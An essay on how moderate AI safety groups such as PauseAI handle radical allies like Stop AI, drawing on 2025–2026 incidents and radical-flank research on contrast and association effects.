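# Should moderate AI safety groups distance themselves from radical allies?

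## What can a moderate group do about a radical ally?

AI safety groups try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Most of them do technical research, brief legislators, advise companies and publish reports. Some people in the same cause think these methods are too slow. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures.

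When a radical ally goes further than a moderate group would, reporters, officials and donors want to know where the group stands. The group can help the ally, keep quiet, object, break off relations, or take a position in between.

According to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by the AI newsletter Transformer in November 2025, Stop AI is the most radical of the main campaign groups. Founded in San Francisco in 2024, it is known for civil disobedience but is formally committed to nonviolence. PauseAI, founded in 2023, is an international federation that campaigns for a temporary pause in training the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI US is a legally separate organisation. ControlAI lobbies politicians and holds no demonstrations. PauseAI says Stop AI exists because PauseAI's leadership would not let Stop AI's future founders carry out illegal actions.

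### Radical compared with whom?

A moderate group here means an organisation that uses lawful, conventional means and that most people regard as reasonable. A radical ally is a person or group with broadly the same cause whose tactics, language or demands go well beyond the moderates'. Such an ally may still be hostile to moderates, as Stop AI has openly been to much of the AI safety world.

"Moderate" and "radical" are relative terms. The sociologist Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, ties them to how legitimate outside audiences consider a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. PauseAI looks radical beside a research institute and moderate beside Stop AI. The labels can also mislead people about what a group wants or does. Freeman (1972), writing on the American women's movement, complained that "reformist" and "radical" "tell us nothing of relevance". Some groups labeled reformist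 had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, while groups labeled radical mostly did educational work.

Part of the confusion is that "radical" can mean several things. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) separates three criteria that scholars use: the methods a group chooses, the extent of the change it seeks, and its rhetoric and willingness to compromise. A group can easily be radical by one criterion and not by another. PauseAI, for example, makes a far-reaching demand by legal means, while somebody who chains himself to a door to make a company publish one safety test is using a radical tactic for a small demand.

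In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), Buck Shlegeris drew a much-discussed division within AI safety, based only on how costly the changes people ask for are. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safeguards for AI companies to use. His "radicals", such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want expensive restrictions on AI development. His "moderates" look for cheap measures that a company could adopt on a small safety budget, and for ways to enlarge that budget a little. Someone whose methods are lawful and quiet can still count as a radical under this scheme. Shlegeris warned that the categories were "probably kind of dumb/misleading", and said he was excited about many radical projects. One advantage he saw in working as a moderate was that he need not ally himself with activists who happen to be on his side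 for the time being.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, replied to the post that people become "moderates" by believing whatever sounds reasonable in their circle, and that the truth may not sound reasonable. Another commenter pointed out that moderate beliefs differ from moderate strategies, and that Shlegeris was defending the strategies. Other readers objected to the label, saying that nobody likes being called a radical. They also said the word implies that the people it describes have overestimated the danger, since few would call stopping AI radical if everyone agreed it was about to kill them.

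This objection seems right about demands. How extreme it is to demand a halt to AI development depends on how likely catastrophe is, and calling the demand radical assumes that catastrophe is unlikely. The objection is weaker when people call tactics radical. People who expect extinction and people who think the risk is remote can agree that a blockade is more radical than a petition, even if they disagree about which one the situation calls for.

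Demands that seem radical can also become respectable quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including some senior executives, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). A national walkout to "Freeze AI Now" followed in October, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed Public Citizen, National Nurses United and the Women's March among the partners. Only the walkout's demand comes close to PauseAI's, and blocking a company's entrance was no more respectable in 2026 than before. Even so, a group that had denounced advocates of a slowdown in 2025 to look reasonable would have had to explain itself a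 year later.

### Three kinds of conduct

Since labels and demands move about so much, it is safer to sort radical allies by what they do.

Chenoweth and Schock count a method as violent if it uses or threatens violence against opponents or bystanders. In November 2025, OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from an individual linked to Stop AI.

**Nonviolent lawbreaking** means breaking the law without using force against people or destroying property, such as by blockade or trespass. Police arrested three Stop AI protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

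**Harsh lawful speech.** The usual case is bitter denunciation of the people who work on AI. That same February, a Stop AI protester climbed onto the stage at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. (The words belong in this category, though getting onto the stage may not.)

Some conduct is hard to classify as either lawful pressure or violence. A hunger strike on a public pavement ordinarily breaks no law and threatens nobody but the striker, so it belongs with lawful pressure, even though a death would change how people saw it. Property destruction falls outside Chenoweth and Schock's definition of violence, which concerns harm to people. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) groups it with violence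 as a radical tactic. A moderate group has good reason to do the same, because a fire or a smashed server room can easily hurt someone, and frightened staff will not distinguish between property destruction and violence.

A moderate group has to treat speech in favour of violence as closer to a threat than to an insult. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 and soon parted ways with him. Transformer reports that he had earlier called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks of AI. Such a remark may well be lawful, but an employer or a frightened engineer will hear it as support for arson.

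The three kinds need separate answers because their effects on moderates can differ even within one movement. Chenoweth and Schock cite Rohlinger's research on the American pro-life movement, which found that moderate organisations could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of more rigid organisations but had to distance themselves when those organisations turned to violence. This evidence comes from one movement in one country, so it supports treating the kinds separately but doesn't establish a rule for each.

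### How radicals help or harm moderates

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that radicals bring to moderates in the same cause. It is called positive when it helps and negative when it harms. Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975 for the more revolutionary women's groups, which could make other feminist organisations look respectable by comparison. Herbert Haines named the effect and studied it systematically in the American civil rights movement, beginning with a 1984 article on how funding for moderate Black organisations changed as militants became more vocal.

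Radical allies can make moderates look better or worse through two psychological mechanisms. In the contrast effect, moderates look more reasonable beside radicals. In the association effect, the audience sees one movement and blames moderates for what radicals do, which Simpson and colleagues call "guilt by association". Their survey experiments found a contrast effect. They also point out that outside the laboratory, moderates may try to dissociate themselves from radicals, while leaders of the opposing movement try to link the two.

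Radicals can also affect a moderate group's success in ways that do not depend on what anyone thinks of the moderates. According to Chenoweth and Schock, radicals can create a crisis that the people in power settle by giving the moderates something, but they can also provoke a crackdown on everyone or discourage ordinary people from taking part. For example, if an AI company faces a blockade every month, one department might decide to negotiate with the safety advocates who do not block doors, while another might stop letting any safety advocate into the building.

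A good deal of what a moderate group does about a radical ally is therefore an attempt to get the contrast without the association.

### From joint planning to a call to the police

Suppose eight members of a group called Halt chain themselves across the entrance of an AI company on the morning of a model release. They hurt nobody and damage nothing, and police arrest them. A moderate group, the Safety Forum, wants a law that would require testing before release. It is meeting with a legislator's staff that week, and some of its volunteers know the protesters. The table lists the Forum's options, from the closest cooperation to the sharpest break.

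| Response | What the Forum says in public | What the Forum does |
|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | "We can offer the company a way out of this dispute." | Agrees the date with Halt beforehand and asks the company for a meeting that afternoon |
| Private contact | Nothing about Halt | Phones Halt's organiser, asks her to keep the fire exits clear and promises no help |
| Silence | "No comment." | Goes to its meeting with the legislator's staff as planned |
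| "Not our method" | "We share the worry about this model. We don't block doors. We want a testing law." | Leaves its relations with Halt as they were |
| Condemnation of the act | "Blocking the entrance was wrong. Staff have a right to get to work." | Still lets Halt's members attend its open meetings |
| Condemnation of the group | "Halt is damaging this cause, and nobody should support it." | Ends contact and refuses to share a platform |
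| Expulsion | "Two of our volunteers took part. They are no longer members." | Removes the two from its rolls and its chat groups |
| Warning the target or the police | "We learned of a plan and told the people it affected", or nothing | Calls the company's security desk the night before |

Joint planning of this sort is good-cop–bad-cop coordination, in which the two sides agree that radicals will apply pressure and moderates will offer the target a way out. Silence is tacit tolerance, in which a group neither condemns nor helps and carries on with its own work. Disavowal requires at least that the Forum publicly reject the act or the group, and it may include cutting ties. Paying the blockaders' legal fees would belong near the top of the table, whatever the Forum told reporters.

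The middle of the scale may offer more than it appears to. In *Acquiring Organizational Legitimacy Through Illegitimate Actions*, Elsbach and Sutton (1992) studied eight controversial and possibly unlawful actions attributed to members of two social movement organisations. The organisations kept the actions separate from their legitimate structures, and their spokespersons then shifted attention from the actions to goals that a wider public shared. This turned the publicity into endorsement and support. The Forum would be doing something similar on a small scale if it said "Not our method" and went straight on to the case for a testing law. The evidence is suggestive at best for the Forum, because the study covers only two organisations, and they were responding to acts by their own members rather than by another group.

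The table also simplifies the options. The Forum can expel only its own members, though it can bar outsiders from events and coalitions. It can combine responses, for example by condemning the blockade while its director still takes calls from Halt's organiser. That combination puts the Forum's deniability at risk, meaning its ability to say credibly that it had no part in what Halt did. Joint planning risks far more, because the denial would be false.

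A warning differs from the other responses because its main purpose is to protect people, not to express disapproval. If the ally planned a peaceful blockade, many members would see calling the police as a disproportionate betrayal, unless the plan put somebody in danger. If the Forum heard that a Halt member was trying to buy a gun, it would call the police before issuing a press statement. Stop AI, itself a radical group, was in roughly that position in November 2025. It denounced a senior member who had allegedly renounced nonviolence, and Transformer reports that the group also told the authorities and AI companies of the possible danger.

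When speech is harsh but lawful, there is usually nobody to warn and no offence to report. If Halt's members only stood on the pavement and called the staff murderers, the Forum could choose anything from silence to a public rebuke. As a last resort it could expel people, but only its own members.

### Who hears the answer

Whatever the Forum says will reach several audiences. In *Protest as a Political Resource*, Lipsky (1968) argued that protest leaders must appeal to four constituencies at the same time: their own organisation's members, the media, third parties to the conflict, and those who can grant what the protesters want. For an AI safety group, the audiences are the public (mostly through the media), officials, AI companies, funders, its own members and the radicals.

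If the Forum says "Blocking the entrance was wrong," its audiences will react differently. The legislator's aide is relieved, because her boss can now be seen with the Forum. Staff at the AI company may be more willing to talk, which matters a great deal to anyone who, like Shlegeris, works by persuading people inside the companies. The company's press office may also be pleased, because it can quote a safety group against the protesters and leave out the part about the dangerous model. A cautious foundation approves, but a donor who gives because he thinks time is short wonders whether the Forum believes its own warnings. Members who joined because the Forum keeps to the law may approve, while those with friends in a police cell may object. Halt's organiser stops answering the Forum's calls, so nobody can ask her about the fire exits before the next protest.

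The public's reaction is the hardest to predict. Transformer writes that activism over AI "might, from the outside, all look the same". If the Forum speaks out, people who had lumped it together with Halt may start to tell them apart, but people who had never heard of the Forum will learn of it in a story about arrests. Silence would avoid that and prevent a conflict with Halt, but the aide would probably see it as evasion.

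Saying different things to different people in private helps only up to a point. Shlegeris values being able to say sharper things privately to the people who need to hear them, and that may work well for technical criticism of a company. It is riskier when the subject is the group's relations with radicals. If the Forum assures the aide that it wants nothing to do with Halt and tells Halt's organiser that it admires her courage, one forwarded message is enough to lose them both.

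## How have AI safety groups drawn the line so far?

Between November 2025 and December 2026, AI safety groups had to respond to all three kinds of conduct. They condemned violence quickly and without reservation. On nonviolent lawbreaking, they mostly set rules for their own volunteers and said little about other people's arrests. The sharpest break between two organisations was over lawful speech.

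There are only a handful of cases, but they suggest fairly well that groups worried mainly about outsiders mistaking them for somebody else. The pattern would be strange if groups had reacted in proportion to how bad the conduct was.

### A founder of Stop AI disappears

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside the office. According to WIRED, a member of the company's communications team wrote on Slack that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The man had posted hours earlier that he no longer belonged to Stop AI. The communications team shared three pictures of him and asked staff to take off their badges when leaving and avoid clothes with the company's logo. Police had received a call shortly before 11 that morning about a man allegedly making threats near the offices, and a recording of police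 radio traffic included an allegation that he might have bought weapons.

Stop AI identified him in a public statement as Sam Kirchner, one of its founders. The group said he had assaulted another member earlier that week, after the member refused him access to funds. It said he had also made remarks renouncing nonviolence, and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it on employees of AI companies. Stop AI said it had kept him from getting the money, told the police of its concerns, expelled him and taken steps to notify security staff at the major American developers.

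Stop AI met Kirchner later on the day of the assault. He accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done, and the group concluded that he posed no immediate threat. It was still in touch with him on Thursday evening. On Friday morning, it found his home in West Oakland unlocked and no sign of him. In its statement, the group said it did not know where he was or what he intended.

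It is hard to see what Stop AI should have done differently once Kirchner had vanished. It warned the companies whose doors it had blocked, knowing that news coverage would focus on a violent founder. Its handling of the days before is more open to question, because a group of activists decided among themselves that a man who had just assaulted one of them was not an immediate danger. Few small groups have anyone qualified to judge that.

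Readers also argued about the end of the statement. Stop AI addressed Kirchner directly, told him "We care about you", and said that as far as it knew he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. It then added the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader found the slogan really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that a co-founder of the group might hurt them, and insisted that Kirchner must never work on AI in any capacity again. Another replied that Stop AI presumably meant only that he had not harmed anyone yet. Even this reading is generous, because by the group's own account he had assaulted a colleague. The personal appeal is easier to defend than the slogan, which was no use to Kirchner or to the people he had frightened. The appeal might have reached him while he was frightened himself and deciding what to do next.

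PauseAI US had no part in any of this, but WIRED's report listed Stop AI, No AGI and Pause AI together as the names under which people had demonstrated outside AI companies. PauseAI US therefore put out its own statement, which condemned all violence and threats of violence, called Stop AI "a completely separate organization", and said that the two had not worked together since Stop AI began. It also described the group's precautions. Volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, and organisers plan protests with the authorities. They turn away signs with words or pictures that could suggest violence, such as blood, and one volunteer has the job of keeping the pavement clear.

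In the same statement, PauseAI US disclosed that on 12 February 2024, before Stop AI existed, it had held a protest outside OpenAI with Kirchner, who was then organising under the name No AGI. PauseAI US said that it had been the main organiser and that the protest had followed its rules. Disclosing this was sensible because, although PauseAI US was accurate in saying it had never worked with Stop AI, a reader who saw only that claim and later found a photograph from 2024 would have felt tricked.

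The joint protest is little reason to fault PauseAI US. It was lawful, and the two sides parted because Kirchner and his co-founder Guido Reichstadter wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors.

### Thirty-four messages on Discord

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, and a few online commentators described him as a "PauseAI activist".

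PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) unequivocally condemns the attack and wishes Altman and his family well. It then sets out what PauseAI knew about the suspect. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages since. None contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and given him a warning. He had held no role in PauseAI, joined none of its campaigns, attended none of its events and received no support from it. PauseAI banned him after the news broke. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but colleagues intervened when they realised that investigators might need the messages.

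The ban came too late to protect anyone, so its main purpose was to show where PauseAI stood. Halting the deletion of the messages mattered more, because PauseAI's defence depended on what they said. If the moderator had deleted them all, outsiders would have had little but PauseAI's word for their contents and might have suspected a cover-up. Admitting that the deletion had begun exposed PauseAI to some of that suspicion, but it also makes the rest of its account easier to believe.

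The earlier warning helps PauseAI less clearly. The group cited it as proof that it takes moderation seriously, but a critic could cite it as proof that PauseAI had noticed something and let him stay. Both readings are fair, though a group that warned nobody would look worse. Anyone who runs a large open forum will eventually be in this position, and PauseAI made a similar point when it said that no organisation can predict or control everyone who joins a public server.

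After stating the facts, PauseAI wrote that concern about advanced AI was mainstream among experts, legislators and the public, and that commentators who used the attack to discredit peaceful advocates were being opportunistic. It also argued that frightened people are more dangerous alone than inside an organised, peaceful movement. This follows the pattern that Elsbach and Sutton found, in which organisations first separate themselves and then turn to shared goals. PauseAI had a better case for separating itself than the two organisations they studied, since the suspect was not a member in any ordinary sense. But turning to the cause is riskier after a firebombing than after a sit-in. Much more of the statement is about PauseAI and its critics than about the people in the house, and an unsympathetic reader could easily resent that.

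Reporters linked the suspect to the movement anyway. On 15 April, Fortune (2026) ran an article on PauseAI and Stop AI as the anti-AI groups "facing questions" after the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that Moreno-Gama had apparently posted as "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The article quoted PauseAI's condemnation fairly, but in the same sentence described PauseAI as the group "whose US branch founder Holly Elmore" had spoken at a Stop the AI Race protest the month before. It thus mentioned Elmore and a lawful protest within a few lines of the suspect, although it connected neither to the attack. Transformer covers AI safety closely and has no obvious wish to smear it. If a careful outlet writes this way, a disavowal will not stop less careful ones from doing the same.

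Transformer also observed that AI safety insiders rebuked the attack while some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated it. Safety groups can expel members and ban people from their servers, but they have much less influence over people who dislike AI for other reasons and have never heard of PauseAI.

### Arrests and a hunger strike outside Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. That day, police arrested protesters at its San Francisco headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later, Elliot Callender began posting daily updates on his hunger strike.

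No moderate group seems to have felt obliged to answer for the arrests as PauseAI had for Moreno-Gama. PauseAI US had set a rule on lawbreaking when it parted with Stop AI's future founders, but the rule covered only its own volunteers. A group can enforce such a rule strictly without commenting on other people's lawbreaking, and moderate groups have usually done so when that lawbreaking was nonviolent.

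A small example is *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), a list of organisations for donors and volunteers that appeared six days after the arrests. Vael Gates, who had founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, helped to compile the list and argued in it that the time left to slow AI down was short and that grassroots groups needed money within weeks. Most of the organisations wrote their own entries. A note at the top said that inclusion "does not imply endorsement of every organization or organizational tactic".

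That line puts tacit tolerance in writing. It keeps Gates from vouching for any particular tactic and names nobody who could take offence. But an official could learn almost nothing from it about which tactics Gates would reject. This seems a reasonable compromise for a list of groups that need money, but a group about to meet a senator's staff would probably have to say more.

Callender used a lawful form of pressure, a hunger strike, to make demands of Anthropic. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reported that he wanted the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves, to stop training and developing AI altogether, and to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that he set eight conditions,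 including a warning that "AI might kill everyone", and promised to end the strike if any one of them was met. Several people joined him for a Thanksgiving "non-meal" in solidarity.

The hunger striker's promise to stop if any single condition was met gave moderates an opening that the arrests did not. A group could press Anthropic to publish a plain warning about the danger, which many moderates want anyway, without supporting or criticizing the fast. Groups also have decent reasons to stay quiet in public, since praise might encourage a 22-year-old to starve himself for longer, and criticism might shame him when he is already weak. People could still call him, or his friends, to ask him to eat.

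The most pointed public criticism of the day of the arrests came from Karthik Tadepalli, who wanted more confrontation. In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026), which does not mention the arrests, he praised the Ban RSI demonstration held for the stock market launch as well attended and energetic, especially for something planned only a couple of days ahead. But he complained that it had been "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some signs were in-jokes, such as "What did METR see?", a reference to an organisation that evaluates AI models. Another scolded the company like a disappointed friend, saying "You said you wouldn't push the frontier." One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then hurried back to the microphone to explain that he meant only RSI. Tadepalli thought a reporter would take all this for a family squabble.

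Tadepalli understood why the protesters were friendly. He quoted one of them, Hu, who had told the writer Michel Justen that "we actually like these people" and that many of them had good characters, but that well-meaning people had often done great damage through naivety or motivated reasoning. Tadepalli also considered whether a harsher protest would drive away the safety-minded staff inside Anthropic. He thought not, because he had helped organise the University of California graduate student strike in 2022. Most of the students he spoke to liked their advisers and worried about hurting them. The organisers explained that the strike was collective, not personal, and every professor he talked to understood.

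The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because the strikers did not object to their professors' work. An Anthropic researcher who works on self-improving systems is doing what the protesters want banned, so he has more reason to take the protest personally, even if he is told not to. But it is unclear whether friendliness was achieving much. Tadepalli quoted a New York Times report by Jasmine Sun that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged staff to stop listening to outside activists even before the protest.

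Tadepalli wanted forceful argument against a company. He did not ask anyone to insult its employees, and he assumed that good people worked there. Other activists had spent the summer arguing about whether that was the right way to see the employees.

### PauseAI disendorses the leaders of PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US both wanted a pause in AI development and both kept to the law, so they had little to quarrel about in their goals or methods. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, had moved from San Francisco to Washington because her group now put most of its effort into helping constituents talk to their elected representatives. PauseAI US was moderate in its methods, but Elmore stood out for the way she talked about people.

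In June 2026, Elmore published two essays defending the practice of calling people out. In the first, on 27 June, she wrote that anyone who holds back from correcting the builders of dangerous AI is sacrificing everybody else to keep those builders comfortable. In the second, two days later, she said that everyone she had called out had already made a conscious "deal with the devil". She went further in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview she shared with her readers on 1 July, in which the podcaster Liron Shapira went through her quarrels with her one at a time. She called a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic a sellout and said that nobody could be serious about safety and work there. She also criticised people who share most of her fears, including Yudkowsky and Shapira himself, a member of PauseAI US.

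PauseAI's charter as an international federation, dated 26 March, required recognised chapters to uphold common standards and carry "greater responsibility for the movement's reputation" (PauseAI Global, 2026). After the attack on Altman's home, the group published an essay, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which again condemned violence and also rejected personal attacks. PauseAI said it rejected such attacks because they are unethical, not because they fail to serve its goals.

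Later that summer, PauseAI's chief executive told supporters by email that the organisation "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". PauseAI limited the break to those leaders and said that it looked forward to building more with its supporters, including those in the United States. Because PauseAI US was legally separate, PauseAI could not dismiss its leaders and could only tell people that it did not support them.

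PauseAI's accompanying principle about the people on the other side was broad: "We do not attack their character. We do not make humans the problem." It endorsed pointing out harmful actions, but said that attacks on character did not fit its commitment to nonviolence, "neither in principle, nor in the outcomes it generates". It also said the movement would not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring to the table.

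Elmore had written of people who work for AI companies or defend them, "This is not something we can be nice about and discuss over tea." She thinks there is no right way to deliver the criticism, because its targets don't want to hear that they are doing wrong. She told Shapira that disputes like these, which some would call the narcissism of small differences, may be the most real conflicts of all, because the two sides have no other disagreements left. She has also written an essay with the Judean People's Front in its title, a reference to the Monty Python film in which tiny liberation movements with nearly identical names hate each other more than they hate the Romans. Several onlookers thought of the same joke when the two PauseAIs fell out.

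### Is it wrong to attack someone's character?

Yudkowsky wrote that PauseAI had legitimate reasons to sever ties, and that in its place he would be "frantic" to do so and would probably change his organisation's name. When someone asked whether he accepted PauseAI's reasoning, he said that his support was not a paragraph-by-paragraph endorsement. He was not a neutral judge, since Elmore had criticised him, but his distinction is useful because someone can think PauseAI was right to leave while disagreeing with its reasons.

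Many people disagreed with its reasoning. They mainly objected that people need to judge character. If a chief executive has broken several promises, his record is a reason not to trust the next one, and it would be odd for an advocacy group to describe the broken promises but refuse to draw that conclusion. One critic called the ability to judge people's characters a foundation of ethical cooperation, and found it absurd to treat such judgements as a kind of violence. Another argued that Elmore's mistake was to misjudge particular people. This critic drew an analogy with an activist who exaggerates the risks of today's AI systems, where the remedy is to be accurate about risk and nobody would respond by banning dramatic statements.

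Some commenters defended PauseAI on the narrower point. One compared it to marriage counselling, where a couple can work on "you keep doing this" but seldom recovers from "you are this kind of person". An onlooker who hears enough complaints about behaviour may infer a judgement of character, but the couple will still get further if nobody says it. Another commenter distinguished between what individuals and organisations should say. An organisation can report that a company made a commitment and later dropped it, because anyone can check that. But the organisation's members will disagree about whether the company's founder is a power-seeker, and once the organisation announces an answer, thousands of people repeat it as the party line.

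The proposal resolves much of the objection, because individual members could still say what they think of a chief executive, and PauseAI could report the promises he has broken without judging his character. It is harder to apply to a small group like PauseAI US, whose director, Elmore, is also its best-known voice. Few readers of her posts will consider whether she is speaking for herself or for the group.

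The weakest part of PauseAI's case was its claim that character attacks breach nonviolence. The claim blurs a distinction the group badly needed in April, when it had to convince people that angry speech about AI is not the same as a firebomb. The practical argument was stronger, as Elmore's call for "Nuremberg trials" of people who work at AI companies shows. Critics took the phrase to mean a special court, retroactive laws and executions. Defenders replied that civilised societies hold trials in place of private revenge, that reckless endangerment is already a crime, and that a court could acquit. They were right that asking for a trial is not a call for violence. But a safety researcher at an AI company who might otherwise give PauseAI a paper to show legislators has little reason to help people who hope to see him put on trial. PauseAI could have based its decision on practical harms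 like this, but it had made a point of not doing so in its essay after the attack.

One sympathetic reader suggested that PauseAI cited a sweeping principle instead of a specific complaint because it probably objected to Elmore's whole manner over a long period. Showing this would have required a long list of posts and quarrels, which would have looked petty and personal. People also expect an organisation to justify a break by citing a general rule, so PauseAI gave one that was broader than its grievance, and critics then attacked the rule. Others suspected that PauseAI acted more from anxiety about funders than from ethics.

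When people did raise specific grievances, they were hard to settle. One AI policy advocate said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he had meant as a joke. Another reader replied that the post had not looked like a joke and that Elmore's reading was the most natural one. A moderate group that publishes its reasons in full can expect to spend weeks on exchanges like this.

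The best case for Elmore is that she makes it easier for others to speak. Shapira disagrees with some of her judgements and thinks she too often asserts them without showing her reasoning, but he credits her with a record of pushing the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. He said that watching her go further let him move in the same direction faster. A sceptic asked whether anyone had written a convincing argument for this effect, and noted that harsh moral condemnation did not seem to have worked well for animal advocates. Shapira replied that he had only personal observation to go on. The sceptic also pointed out that Elmore gives different reasons for her approach. She holds that the situation is an emergency, that polite criticism is easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that callouts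 bring in donations and recruits.

The evidence of harm was no better. One person said they had hesitated to join PauseAI's British group because they assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. Another had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year over things PauseAI US had done. These are plain cases of the association effect, and groups rarely hear about such losses because people who stay away don't usually explain why. But people who comment on a quarrel are not a fair sample of the public, and nobody counted the recruits Elmore's bluntness attracted.

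One commenter predicted that Elmore's posts would seem level-headed to most Americans if AI caused mass unemployment or an industrial disaster on the scale of Bhopal. After such a disaster, a promise never to question anyone's character would look naive. This is a fair warning about making that promise, but a weaker defence of Elmore's manner, because a false accusation against someone would still be false after a disaster.

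Both organisations still had "PauseAI" in their names. One commenter suggested a deal in which Elmore would give up the brand, start a group with a more combative name and be slightly more careful about criticising people. Yudkowsky would have changed PauseAI's own name. Another commenter pointed out that this would reward the side PauseAI thought was in the wrong, but that it was also the only change PauseAI could make without anyone's permission. Volunteers found the dispute confusing, and newcomers were even less likely to understand it.

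Reminding people that two groups are separate does not seem to be enough to separate their reputations. A note attached to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post about PauseAI, described PauseAI US as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". A commenter replied that public perception does not work like that, and that when one of the two does something good, it reflects well on the other. Presumably, when one does something bad, it also reflects badly on the other.

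## Do moderates gain or lose when the public sees radicals beside them?

Some comments on the PauseAI dispute were clear examples of the association effect, but they could not show whether the contrast effect outweighs it. Researchers have tried to test this, mostly by describing climate or animal rights protests to people and asking whom they support.

On the whole, a moderate group with its own name gains either a little support or none from having radicals beside it. The radicals lose support, and sometimes the wider movement does too. Only one of these experiments varied what the moderates said about the radicals, and in it the moderates gained only when they distanced themselves. None of the studies covered AI.

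### Reading about two groups

In most experiments on separate groups, all participants read the same description of a moderate group. Some also read about a radical group, while others read about a second moderate one. If the first moderate group is more popular among participants who read about the radical group, the radical group must be the reason, because nothing else differs.

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments of this kind, with a total of 2,772 participants. In the animal rights experiment, some of the 1,116 participants read about activists who held marches and teach-ins. Others read about activists who blocked traffic, poured animal blood on streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. All of them then read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, a group that held demonstrations with singing and speeches. Support for this group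 averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among those who had read about the radical activists and 5.01 among those who had read about the marchers.

In the climate experiment, which had 1,656 participants, the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for a moderate climate group was 73 out of 100 when it appeared beside these radicals and 69 when it appeared beside peaceful marchers. Both gains are about 0.14 of a standard deviation, which is small (researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium).

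The researchers also varied the demands of the group shown beside the moderates. Some participants read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The change in demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. If the same holds for AI, PauseAI's demand for a halt would do little to raise support for a cautious research institute, though a blockade might do more.

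People saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more, as the contrast effect predicts. But the climate experiment also showed a trace of the association effect. Participants who saw the moderates beside radicals thought that other people supported the moderates more, and once the researchers controlled for this belief, the remaining direct effect of the radicals was negative. Both effects may therefore operate in the same person, with contrast having the stronger effect overall. Simpson and colleagues also admit that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Someone who gets a moderate group's leaflet months after seeing a blockade on the news might remember only that the group has something to do with AI protests.

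Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found one clear gain for moderates and one doubtful one. They defined support as willingness to join a group's protests, give it money and share its posts. In one study, 485 people in the United Kingdom read an invented newspaper article about protests against a university that had cut its sustainable catering. In the article, a group called PlanetVeg protested peacefully. Support for PlanetVeg was half a standard deviation higher when a second group, SuperGreens, harassed people and injured a security guard than when SuperGreens was also peaceful.

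Their other study, with 455 participants, used an American campaign against fracking. The radicals rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. This time the moderates' gain was only 0.16 of a standard deviation and not statistically significant. Participants who cared a good deal about the environment did support the moderates more when radicals were present, while those who cared little showed no change. (The gap between these two sorts of participant was not significant either, so it is only a hint.)

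Dasch and colleagues suggest one reason for the weaker result. The fracking article mentioned that the two groups were once a single group that split over tactics, whereas the catering article gave PlanetVeg and SuperGreens no shared past. If that is the reason, it is bad news for PauseAI, whose history with the founders of Stop AI is much like the one in the fracking article. But the two studies also differed in country, cause and degree of violence, and any of these could explain the weaker result.

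The larger gain did not replicate. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). His sample gave him about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. By a rough calculation, his result is consistent with anything from a loss of 0.3 standard deviations to a gain of nearly 0.4. It is therefore evidence against the original gain of half a standard deviation, but hardly any evidence against the small gain that Simpson and colleagues reported.

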